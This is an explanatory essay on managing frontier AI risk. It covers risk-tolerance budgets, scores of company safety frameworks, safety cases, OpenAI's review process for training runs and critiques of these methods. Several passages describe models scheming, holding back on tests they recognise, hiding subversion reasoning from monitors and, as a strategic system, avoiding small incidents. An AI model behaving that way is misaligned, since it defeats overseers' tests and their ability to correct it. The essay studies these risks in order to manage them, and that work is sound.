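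The resulting rule, to apply level 3 if the model scores 60 percent, looks much like a capability threshold, but the chain also records why level 3 is the right response. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards for a model with High capabilities, but an outsider can't tell from the threshold how much protection is adequate. With the chain, a critic who thinks thieves would succeed 20 percent of the time can put in that figure and find that level 3 is too weak (6% × 20% = 1.2%). The developer can also respond to changes outside the model. If more criminals start using AI, or better tools for it appear, the risk rises even though the model's test score stays the same. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to track external risk indicators as well.

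The example covers only theft. A criminal with an ordinary paid account doesn't need to steal the model, and level 3 security would do little to stop him. The developer would need a second control indicator for that route, such as the number of successful jailbreaks a month, and both routes would count towards the same 1 percent. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that the developer divides among different capabilities and the harms they could cause, so if theft uses up 0.6 percentage points, only 0.4 are left for everything else.

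A more serious difficulty is that nobody can yet estimate the numbers with much confidence. Campos and colleagues admit that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how AI would cause real-world harm, and that current methods can't rigorously show that a set of controls keeps risk below a tolerance. A developer can use their chain to see which estimates it needs and where each one goes. But until better estimates exist, it could fill the chain with guesses and get an answer that looks more precise than it is.

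### Safeguards, and when to prepare them

In risk treatment, the developer adopts measures to meet its control thresholds. Containment measures restrict access to the model, mainly by preventing theft, and confine a model that might escape its developers' control. Deployment measures reduce the harm from use of the model, for instance by filtering its inputs and outputs or checking who the customers are.

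Developers need assurance processes when models become so capable that tests can no longer show them to be harmless. These processes are meant to provide evidence that a model able to cause harm won't do so. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated one that could strongly guarantee this for language models. Campos and colleagues ask developers to present a credible plan for developing one and to state its assumptions.

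Unlike an aircraft, whose risks arise mainly in flight, an AI model could cause harm while it is still in training, if its developers lose control of it. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor both kinds of indicator from training onwards. They also want developers to finish most of the preparation before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and staff who prepare early are under less pressure to compromise to meet a release date. Developers can use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, to predict which thresholds a new model is likely to cross.

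### Who decides and who checks

Governance determines who makes these decisions and who can challenge them. Each risk has an owner, a senior manager responsible for it. Under the cybersecurity rule above, the owner would follow a protocol written in advance to decide whether to go ahead with a model that scores 60 percent. A chief risk officer runs the risk management process and challenges such decisions, but doesn't own any risks. Campos and colleagues insist on this separation because the managers who decide are under pressure to meet deadlines and performance targets.

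Internal auditors check whether the process and the safeguards work, including whether the company has reached security level 3. They are employees, but they report to the board's audit committee so that the managers they inspect can't pressure them. Outside auditors cover subjects that the internal team doesn't know well enough. The board oversees senior management and is supposed to think further ahead.

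Campos and colleagues add culture and transparency to these formal roles. Staff need to be able to report problems without retaliation, because each layer of management has reasons to pass on good news and omit bad news. The company also has to tell outsiders about its risks, its decision-making and any incidents.

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, and US rules also require them to have an audit committee and an outside auditor for their accounts. An AI company could copy these structures without first solving any problem in risk modelling. They might work less well for AI safety, because auditors have settled rules for judging accounts but few for judging whether a model is safe.

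### How twelve company frameworks scored

SaferAI later turned its framework into a scoring system. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Each score is a percentage, from 0 if the company doesn't mention the matter to 100 if its provisions could hardly be better. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The four parts of the SaferAI framework count equally. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another for the other three parts, then two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

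| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
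| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that adopts the best provision any of the twelve has written for each criterion. It would score 54 percent of the available marks, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could do much better simply by copying one another. That would work only if provisions written for one company suited another.

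The gap between the median and the composite is widest for governance, at 55 percentage points. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. But OpenAI scored 90 percent for both its Safety Advisory Group and its board oversight, and G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 percent for its management risk committee. Anthropic scored 75 percent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, although it is unclear whether that officer's role is to make decisions or to challenge them.

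Risk analysis and evaluation has the smallest gap, 22 points, because even the best provisions are weak. No company scored above 10 percent for setting measurable targets for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. None scored above 50 percent for showing that its pairs of thresholds keep the remaining risk acceptable. Scores were also very low for finding unknown risks and for stating a risk tolerance.

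Stelling and colleagues suggest that mature governance practices exist but few companies use them, while the methods needed for analysis may not exist yet. They see a similar split among safeguards. The best provisions for keeping a model secure scored 74 percent, perhaps because companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, whereas the best provisions against misuse scored 40 percent.

Companies with the most capable models didn't always have the best governance provisions. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored below the median, and G42 came second. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a company with weaker models can publish ambitious promises more easily because it faces less pressure to act on them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

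### Promises that became vaguer

Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had two separate cybersecurity thresholds with quantitative benchmarks. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced them with a single shared definition. The threshold for AI research used to give doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but now refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Google DeepMind also stopped naming the internal councils that review its decisions.

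The new threshold definition is vaguer, so outsiders have less to check Google DeepMind against, though the company may apply it as strictly as the old one. Google DeepMind gave no clear reason for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned that the old thresholds were badly set or simply wanted more discretion.

The changes at xAI are harder to excuse. Between February and August 2025, the company dropped a commitment to have outside testers attack its safeguards and changed many promises from "would" to "may". Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the specific cyber capability thresholds in the company's draft, and the final version in August no longer contained them.

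Anthropic's later decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally was a bigger change than any of these, but the company explained it at length, so outsiders can at least dispute its argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main justification was a collective action problem, in which a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

### How much the scores prove

Stelling and colleagues judged documents, which may not match what companies do. A company may be more careful than its documents show, or it may break the promises it publishes. When xAI released Grok 4, for example, it published no model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, despite a commitment to share such results. The scores also measure whether a provision is present, not whether it is good, so a company can earn marks for a clearly defined threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous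 model. Scoring involves judgement too, and two reasonable people might disagree over whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 percent.

Some of the scores are also out of date, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their documents. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the same versions METR listed in its comparison.

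The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies and judged their safety frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. These grades cannot be converted into SaferAI's percentages to measure progress, and the panel considered more than published frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- without a published framework, largely because of the Chinese rules they operate under.

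The institute found that several companies had published fuller frameworks since its last edition, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. It advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and it couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. So at least some of the gaps SaferAI found in 2025 remained in mid-2026.

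Companies can object that SaferAI graded them against its own framework. Three of the six people who wrote that framework, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, also took part in the scoring, and the team drew all 65 criteria from it. A company that considers the probability of an AI-assisted attack unknowable would lose marks for not stating one, even though the two sides disagree about whether anyone can estimate such probabilities. Mistral made a similar complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index, which ranked it last. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the company said the index didn't suit its way of developing models, which users can download and modify.

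SaferAI defends its criteria on the grounds that they come from industries with long experience of severe risk, and that many of them match practices that AI experts broadly support. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in a field this young. They also published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so critics can change the criteria or the scores and see how the results differ.

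The objection is strongest against the scores for risk analysis and evaluation, where the criteria assume that a company should start from a risk tolerance and derive paired indicators from it. It is much weaker against the governance scores, because a company can see the value of an internal auditor without accepting SaferAI's method, and many firms outside AI already have one. The objection doesn't apply to the comparison between successive versions of a framework, because anyone can read the old and new wording side by side.

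California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework, so a company takes on more legal risk by making specific promises than by promising to do what it considers appropriate.

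## The view that developers should argue for safety case by case

A company could adopt every provision on SaferAI's list and still release a dangerous model, because the list covers how the company runs itself, while the danger depends on each model and what people can do with it. Advocates of safety cases think nobody yet knows enough about frontier AI to write a checklist that would guarantee a safe model. They want developers to explain why they believe a particular model is safe in a particular setting, and to show the evidence to people who will try to find fault with it.

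A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough before they develop or deploy it. "Safe enough" here means that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case, like SaferAI's method, requires someone to set a risk tolerance.

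Requiring a safety case differs from setting capability thresholds mostly in who bears the burden of proof. If a model stays below every threshold, the developer may proceed, even if its staff know of a worrying fact that no test covers. A developer that has to argue for safety must address that fact or leave a gap in the argument that a reviewer can see.

### The parts of a case, and a short example

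A safety case starts with a claim about one system in one setting. The developer breaks the claim into smaller claims, explains why the main claim follows from them, and supports each smaller claim with evidence. The developer also looks for and answers defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning.

For weaker models, the natural argument is inability, meaning that the model can't do the harmful thing however hard someone tries to make it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. It identifies ways attackers could cause harm, derives test tasks from them, specifies how to run the tests, and connects the results to the main claim.

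In a short invented example, a company wants to offer a model through a chat app that can't run programs or reach the internet. The company claims that the app would not give criminals with little hacking skill a realistic way to shut down a hospital's computers. It argues that any such attack includes a hard step, and that the model can't do the hard steps.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
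| --- | --- | --- |
| Every realistic attack includes at least one of three hard steps | Records of past attacks, interviews with hospital security staff | Someone finds a route that avoids all three |
| The test tasks are no harder than the real steps | Professional hackers compare the tasks with real hospital networks | Many hospitals have weaker defences than those the hackers looked at |
| The model fails the tasks | Results from hundreds of attempts at each task | The model succeeds occasionally, and criminals can try thousands of times |
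| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Experts wrote the prompts, gave the model extra tools and trained it further on hacking | The model recognised the tests and held back |

The argument has a gap, because a model might be unable to break into a network itself but able to explain the method to a patient beginner. The company would need another claim to rule this out, perhaps supported by a trial in which beginners attempt the tasks with and without the model. Developers that rely on capability thresholds often assume, without writing it down, that a model that can't carry out an attack can't help a beginner do it either. Goemans and colleagues note that existing capability tests depend on implicit arguments of this kind, and they want developers to make them explicit.

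The case also covers only the chat app. If the company later lets the model run programs on the internet, it has to make a new case, because criminals could then have the model carry out the easier steps very quickly.

An inability argument also stops working once the model can do the harm. OpenAI could no longer use one for Astra in cybersecurity after finding that the model had reached the Critical level. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes three other families of argument. In a control argument, the developer claims that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. In a trustworthiness argument, it claims that the model could do serious harm but wouldn't. In a deference argument, it relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people have good reason to trust. All three are harder to support than inability, because the developer can no longer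 point to a task that the model fails.

### From oil platforms to AI companies

Safety cases have a long history in industries where accidents kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces them to aerospace, nuclear power and car-making. The best-known British example comes from the oil industry, where a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations made this a legal duty in 1992.

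The UK AI Security Institute, a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, took up the idea for AI in 2024. Nobody could yet write a complete case for a much more capable system, so its researchers began with sketches and templates, hoping the gaps would show what research to do next. Some of these researchers worked with Goemans on the cyber template.

By late 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both begun to build safety cases into their research and governance, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried out an inability argument about scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that the developers don't want. They gave models 5 tests of stealth and 11 of whether a model understands its own situation,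 and argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes Anthropic's promise, in its 2025 policy, to develop an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The company would have to identify the most immediate risks from such models and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. This is harder than reporting a test score, because a low score alone doesn't explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

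### OpenAI's requirement for training runs

Developers usually discuss safety cases as something to finish before releasing a model. OpenAI applied the idea to training after the Hugging Face incident in July. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run."

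OpenAI's guidelines require documentation that would "ideally" rise to the level of a safety case. The company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model by OpenAI's staff or customers.

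*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed review procedure, which is more demanding than the wording suggests. The training team first writes its case. Another staff member looks for holes in it, writes a dissent and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is sound. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

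By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It also said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and admitted that these requirements slow its releases.

In September, OpenAI published guidance on how to make a safety case. The document covers safeguards, operating rules and the investigation of incidents, and the company was still working on a framework to codify them. An outsider can use it to judge OpenAI's procedure, but not to check the argument for a particular training run. Under the guidelines, the case goes to internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, and to auditors, but not to the public. OpenAI does promise to publish the findings of investigations into serious misalignment incidents and the changes it makes afterwards.

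Outsiders may learn more from four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November to examine its work from inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI says that this work complements its safety cases. The reports were still to come when the agreements were signed.

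Apollo's assignment shows what the claims in a real case might look like. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four that Apollo will test:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
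- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

### How much confidence a case can support

Breaking a large claim into small ones makes it easier to examine, but doubts about the small claims add up. If a case depends on ten independent claims all being true, and reviewers are 99 percent confident in each, they should be only about 90 percent confident in the whole (0.99<sup>10</sup>). To be 99.9 percent confident in the whole, they would need about 99.99 percent confidence in each claim, and few claims about how a language model behaves have evidence that strong.

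A safety argument can fail even if the model is safe, so a 10 percent chance that the argument fails isn't a 10 percent chance of disaster. The hospital case, for example, would fail if the test tasks turned out to be too hard, but the model might still be useless to criminals. The figure measures how much the argument can reassure anyone, and 90 percent confidence isn't very reassuring when the potential harm is severe.

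Murray and colleagues point out that simple ways of combining confidence also tend to assume that the arguments are independent. This assumption matters less than one might expect when ten claims must all be true and each is held with 99 percent confidence. Confidence in the whole would still be 90 percent if no two claims could fail together, and it would be 99 percent if they always failed together.

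The assumption is much more dangerous when a developer offers several arguments for the same conclusion. If three arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong and are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 percent. If one hidden flaw would defeat them all, that chance could be as high as 10 percent, a hundred times greater.

Apollo's four claims are open to this problem. If a model can hide its reasoning, the last claim is false, and the absence of visible attempts at subversion, in tests or in everyday use, is much weaker evidence because the model may have hidden those attempts too. Four clean results could therefore provide little more evidence than one. In a good safety case, the developer would acknowledge this and focus mostly on the last claim, since the others depend on it.

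Numerical risk models can supply some of the evidence in a safety case, such as evidence that the developer has identified and estimated all the key hazards, but each step in the case still requires high confidence.

### Leveson's objection

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. She developed system-theoretic process analysis, which Koessler and Schuett encouraged AI companies to use. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to read doubtful evidence in its favour. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a traditional hazard analysis.

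Her worry has a precedent. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the aircraft shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company can't point to decades of use, but it may still be inclined to assume its model is safe if it has spent a fortune on it and competitors are close behind.

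Leveson's objection also applies to hazards that nobody has listed. The company in the hospital example might defend its claim perfectly and still release a model that helps criminals attack a water supply, because nobody considered that hazard. Murray and colleagues see this as a difference between safety cases and their own method. They try to map every way a model could cause harm, whereas a safety case covers the scenarios that bear on a particular line of argument.

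Defenders of safety cases can reply that confirmation bias affects any assessment a company makes of its own product, and that a written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. These defenders would have independent reviewers examine the argument, require the developer to record and answer defeaters, and reopen the case whenever new evidence arrives. OpenAI's guidelines include a version of each of these measures, and the mandatory dissent comes close to what Leveson wants, because whoever writes it has to find out why the run might be unsafe.

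How well this works depends on how independent the critics are. The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it failed to do its job properly. At OpenAI, the dissenter and the senior leaders with vetoes all work for the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, so that it isn't concentrated at one level of management.

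Apollo is in a better position because it has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and the right to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

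The reply is weaker on hazards that nobody has listed. Reviewers from other fields may notice something the developer missed, and keeping the case up to date helps the developer avoid repeating old mistakes. But a developer can only update its case after somebody has noticed the hazard, which may be too late if the harm is severe and happens quickly. OpenAI's guidelines call for a complete account of residual risk, and thezvi worries that this still means listing dangers one by one. He thinks fully adopting the guidelines would put the company far ahead of current practice, but still wouldn't produce a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

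## The view that frontier AI risk resists standard methods

Capability thresholds, risk models and safety cases all require someone to write down in advance what could go wrong. A developer can't test for an ability that nobody has thought of, estimate the probability of an event that nobody has described, or answer an objection that nobody has raised. Some critics doubt that better lists of possible harms would solve this. Others object that some harms can't be measured, or that AI developers don't have the past accidents that older industries learned from. Answering one of these objections often doesn't answer the others.

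### Outcomes that nobody can list

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a new medicine. Doctors may worry that a new drug will damage the liver. They already know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and what it costs, so they only need a trial to estimate how often the drug causes it.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues think frontier AI poses a harder problem, because nobody can complete the list. The probabilities of all the separate outcomes must add up to 100 percent, so an analyst who gives 90 percent to "no disaster" and divides the other 10 percent among four kinds of disaster has implicitly given zero to a fifth kind. She can add a category called "anything else", but she has no good way to decide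 how likely it is or how much damage it would do.

People tend to fill this gap by relying on past events. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

### Joining scenarios to estimates

Carpenter and colleagues don't conclude that estimation is hopeless. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those known to God alone. Nobody can estimate the last group, but people can shrink it by imagining more. They propose a procedure for doing this repeatedly:

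1. An agency, which could be a public body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimate how likely the story is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for any real events that happen in the meantime.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes the result along with the story, and starts on another story.

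The US government already does something similar for terrorism insurance. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday, although no such attack had ever happened. This is a precedent only for estimating losses, which is the easier half of the procedure. Insurers know what buildings in Atlanta are worth, but they have much less evidence about how likely such an attack is.

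A hypothetical example shows what the procedure could add. Suppose recorded AI accidents cost an average of $100 million a year. The underwriters read a story about an attack on a power grid, give it a 1 in 200 chance each year, and estimate the damage at $40 billion. The story adds $200 million to the expected yearly loss ($40 billion ÷ 200), for a total of $300 million. An analyst who relied only on the record would miss two-thirds of that total.

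Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but their proof measures only how far the unimaginative analyst falls short of the imaginative one, not how far either is from the truth. It also assumes that the underwriters' estimates are sound on average. If the underwriters consistently exaggerate, imagining more disasters makes the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues analyze this case separately and find that anxious underwriters could trigger a needless ban that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided.

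The main safeguard Carpenter and colleagues propose is to keep the storytellers and the underwriters apart, so that the underwriters feel free to call a frightening story very unlikely. This seems sensible, but nobody knows how well underwriters can judge stories about AI. Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the procedure, and think the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it.

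They also admit that some events will remain unimagined. Writers may favour dramatic or familiar disasters, and people who have imagined many scenarios may become overconfident about what they have missed. An AI system working against its overseers might choose a harm because nobody had thought of it. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, but secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

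### Harms that have no unit

Even once people have imagined them, harms to rights are harder to count than deaths or destroyed buildings. The EU's AI Act defines risk much as Guide 51 does, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the harms it covers include those to fundamental rights such as privacy, free expression and a fair trial. Ziosi and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, write that discrimination and other human-rights harms are hard to capture in clear estimates. They add that this is true even of rough or purely verbal estimates.

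*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains why harms to rights and democracy are hard to measure. A loss of privacy may leave no visible damage, only a fear of future misuse or a reluctance to speak freely. The same interference can also matter much more to one person than to another. These harms also have no common unit. An EU court once awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully sent abroad, but a price in euros makes little sense for democracy or free expression. In its assessment of the AI Act, the Commission said it couldn't quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

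Even a perfect unit would leave another objection. Many lawyers think of rights as limits on what a government or company may do to a person. If a developer adds up harms and benefits, a large enough benefit to everyone else can outweigh an unfair trial for one defendant, which the right exists to prevent. Access Now, a digital rights group, opposed the Commission's risk-based plans before the Act existed and called for a rights-based approach instead. The Act tries both to protect rights and to regulate risk, and Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, write that empirical knowledge played a relatively small role in its design.

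Gasiola and colleagues think the two jobs are compatible. An assessor doesn't need to put a price on each right, because she can rank interferences by severity, as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another. She should assess severity first, and probability only if the interference is serious, so that a grave interference isn't overlooked because it is unlikely. She should then weigh the harm against the system's purpose. For example, the Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

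Ranking harms to rights answers the claim that nobody can compare them, but it doesn't make the calculations SaferAI wants possible. A ranking shows that one harm is worse than another but not how much worse, so it can't be used to decide whether a 1 percent chance of a "very high" harm is better or worse than a 10 percent chance of a "high" one. A developer also can't divide a ranking among several risks as it could a budget. And anyone who uses a ranking that treats some interferences as wrong whatever the benefit has accepted the rights lawyers' main point and stopped calculating for those interferences.

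Even the probability depends on whether risk is measured per conversation or per year. If a chatbot seriously harms a user in one conversation out of a million, its maker can truthfully call the risk per conversation tiny, but at 100 million conversations a year it should expect about 100 such harms annually. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever interpretation puts their system in a lower risk category. They recommend estimating risk under several interpretations, which would at least make the choice visible.

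None of this makes it harder to state the severity of a pandemic. The argument from rights is a strong objection to putting all the harms of AI on a single scale, but a weak one to a developer's aim of limiting the chance of mass death. A company framework that covers only mass death largely avoids the objection by leaving out other harms.

### Learning without accidents

Harms to rights are hard to measure, but they may happen often enough for regulators to learn from them. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that methods for managing risks to fundamental rights are less mature than those for health and safety, and that authorities enforcing the Act should therefore strongly emphasize learning quickly. The damage from a catastrophe, by contrast, would be obvious, but there is no record to learn from.

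Other industries learned much from disasters. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms only after the Piper Alpha fire. A regulator could respond because the disaster was over and its harm was limited. Nobody could do the same after permanently losing control of an AI system. Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control is especially hard to estimate because there is little relevant historical data.

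A record without catastrophes is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 50 percent a year, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance of getting through four years without one (0.5<sup>4</sup>). SaferAI's example set a limit of less than 1 percent a year. To be 95 percent confident from the record alone that this limit was being met, a regulator would need about 300 years without a catastrophe (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). The models would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers replace them every few months.

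Gasiola and colleagues point out that some analysts would assign a probability of zero to an event that has never appeared in their data. A company that adopted this rule would have a reason to collect as little data as possible. An analyst can avoid this problem by starting from a prior, an initial estimate that she revises as evidence comes in. But with no catastrophes on record, the result will depend heavily on the prior she chooses.

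Defenders of risk management can reply that an industry doesn't need a catastrophe to learn. Drug researchers studied poisoning in animals before they studied it in patients, and AI developers can run dangerous tests in isolated systems. Developers also learn from smaller incidents. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face attack, which fell far short of a catastrophe.

The reply works better for some dangers than for others. Criminals who use AI for fraud or hacking will probably cause many small incidents before a large one, whereas a system that is deliberately hiding its aims has good reason to avoid small incidents. Carpenter and colleagues similarly suggest modelling the harmful acts of such a system as arriving without any pattern, because a strategic system would avoid revealing when it is likely to act.

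People also learn little from small incidents that nobody reports. According to Ziosi and colleagues, public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and are hard to combine. Medicine took more than a century to build the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that let doctors count the harms of drugs. Part of the record on AI is therefore missing because nobody has built the systems to keep it, and governments could fix that without waiting for a disaster.

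### Waiting until the methods exist

One response is to slow or stop development. If nobody can list the possible outcomes, and the worst would leave nobody able to correct the mistake, then a developer that goes ahead is risking other people's lives without knowing the odds. Delay has drawbacks, but people can reverse it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

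The calls in 2026 to pace development have mostly asked for less than a halt until better methods exist. In November, for example, Dario Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days to allow time for checks. Anthropic still relies on thresholds and risk reports, so Amodei isn't a sceptic about risk management in the way that supporters of a ban may be.

European law offers a precedent for both sides. The EU requires approval before a company can sell a medicine, but providers of most high-risk AI systems assess themselves, and public authorities step in later. Smuha and Yeung call this approach "permissive rather than precautionary" in *The European Union's AI Act*. In 2019 an expert group advised the Commission to take a precautionary approach to AI that threatened unacceptable or substantial harm, but Smuha and Yeung report that the Commission ignored this advice in its first plans. The final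 Act bans some uses, and *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes its bans on biometric mass surveillance as precautionary. However, banning a specific use is much easier than halting a general-purpose technology because of uses that nobody can specify.

Carpenter and colleagues give the best answer from risk management, which is that someone can always imagine the end of the world, and a large enough imagined loss will outweigh any benefit from AI, however unlikely the loss is. They therefore think a horrific scenario shouldn't automatically lead to the most restrictive rule, and that analysts should also consider how people would respond to the danger. This is a fair objection to a ban based only on an imagined scenario. It is less persuasive if many experts consider the catastrophe reasonably likely, because the case for delay then doesn't depend on multiplying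 a tiny probability by a vast loss.

Supporters of a ban also have to explain how it would end. Scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe only if they could show it, and they would probably need tests, risk models and structured arguments to do so. A ban might give them time to improve these tools, but it wouldn't remove the need for them. In the meantime, somebody would need a threshold to decide which training runs the ban covered.

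### Making society more resilient

Other sceptics draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to spread. They consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too poorly founded to guide policy. Governments therefore shouldn't use them to justify drastic restrictions, they argue, which could concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on the same systems.

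They would rather make society resilient, so that it can absorb harm and recover whatever the cause. For example, email providers can filter fraudulent messages without knowing which model wrote them, and better pandemic protection would help whether a germ came from a laboratory, an animal or a terrorist using a chatbot. This approach is attractive if nobody can list the dangers, because a good defence may also work against an attack its designers never imagined.

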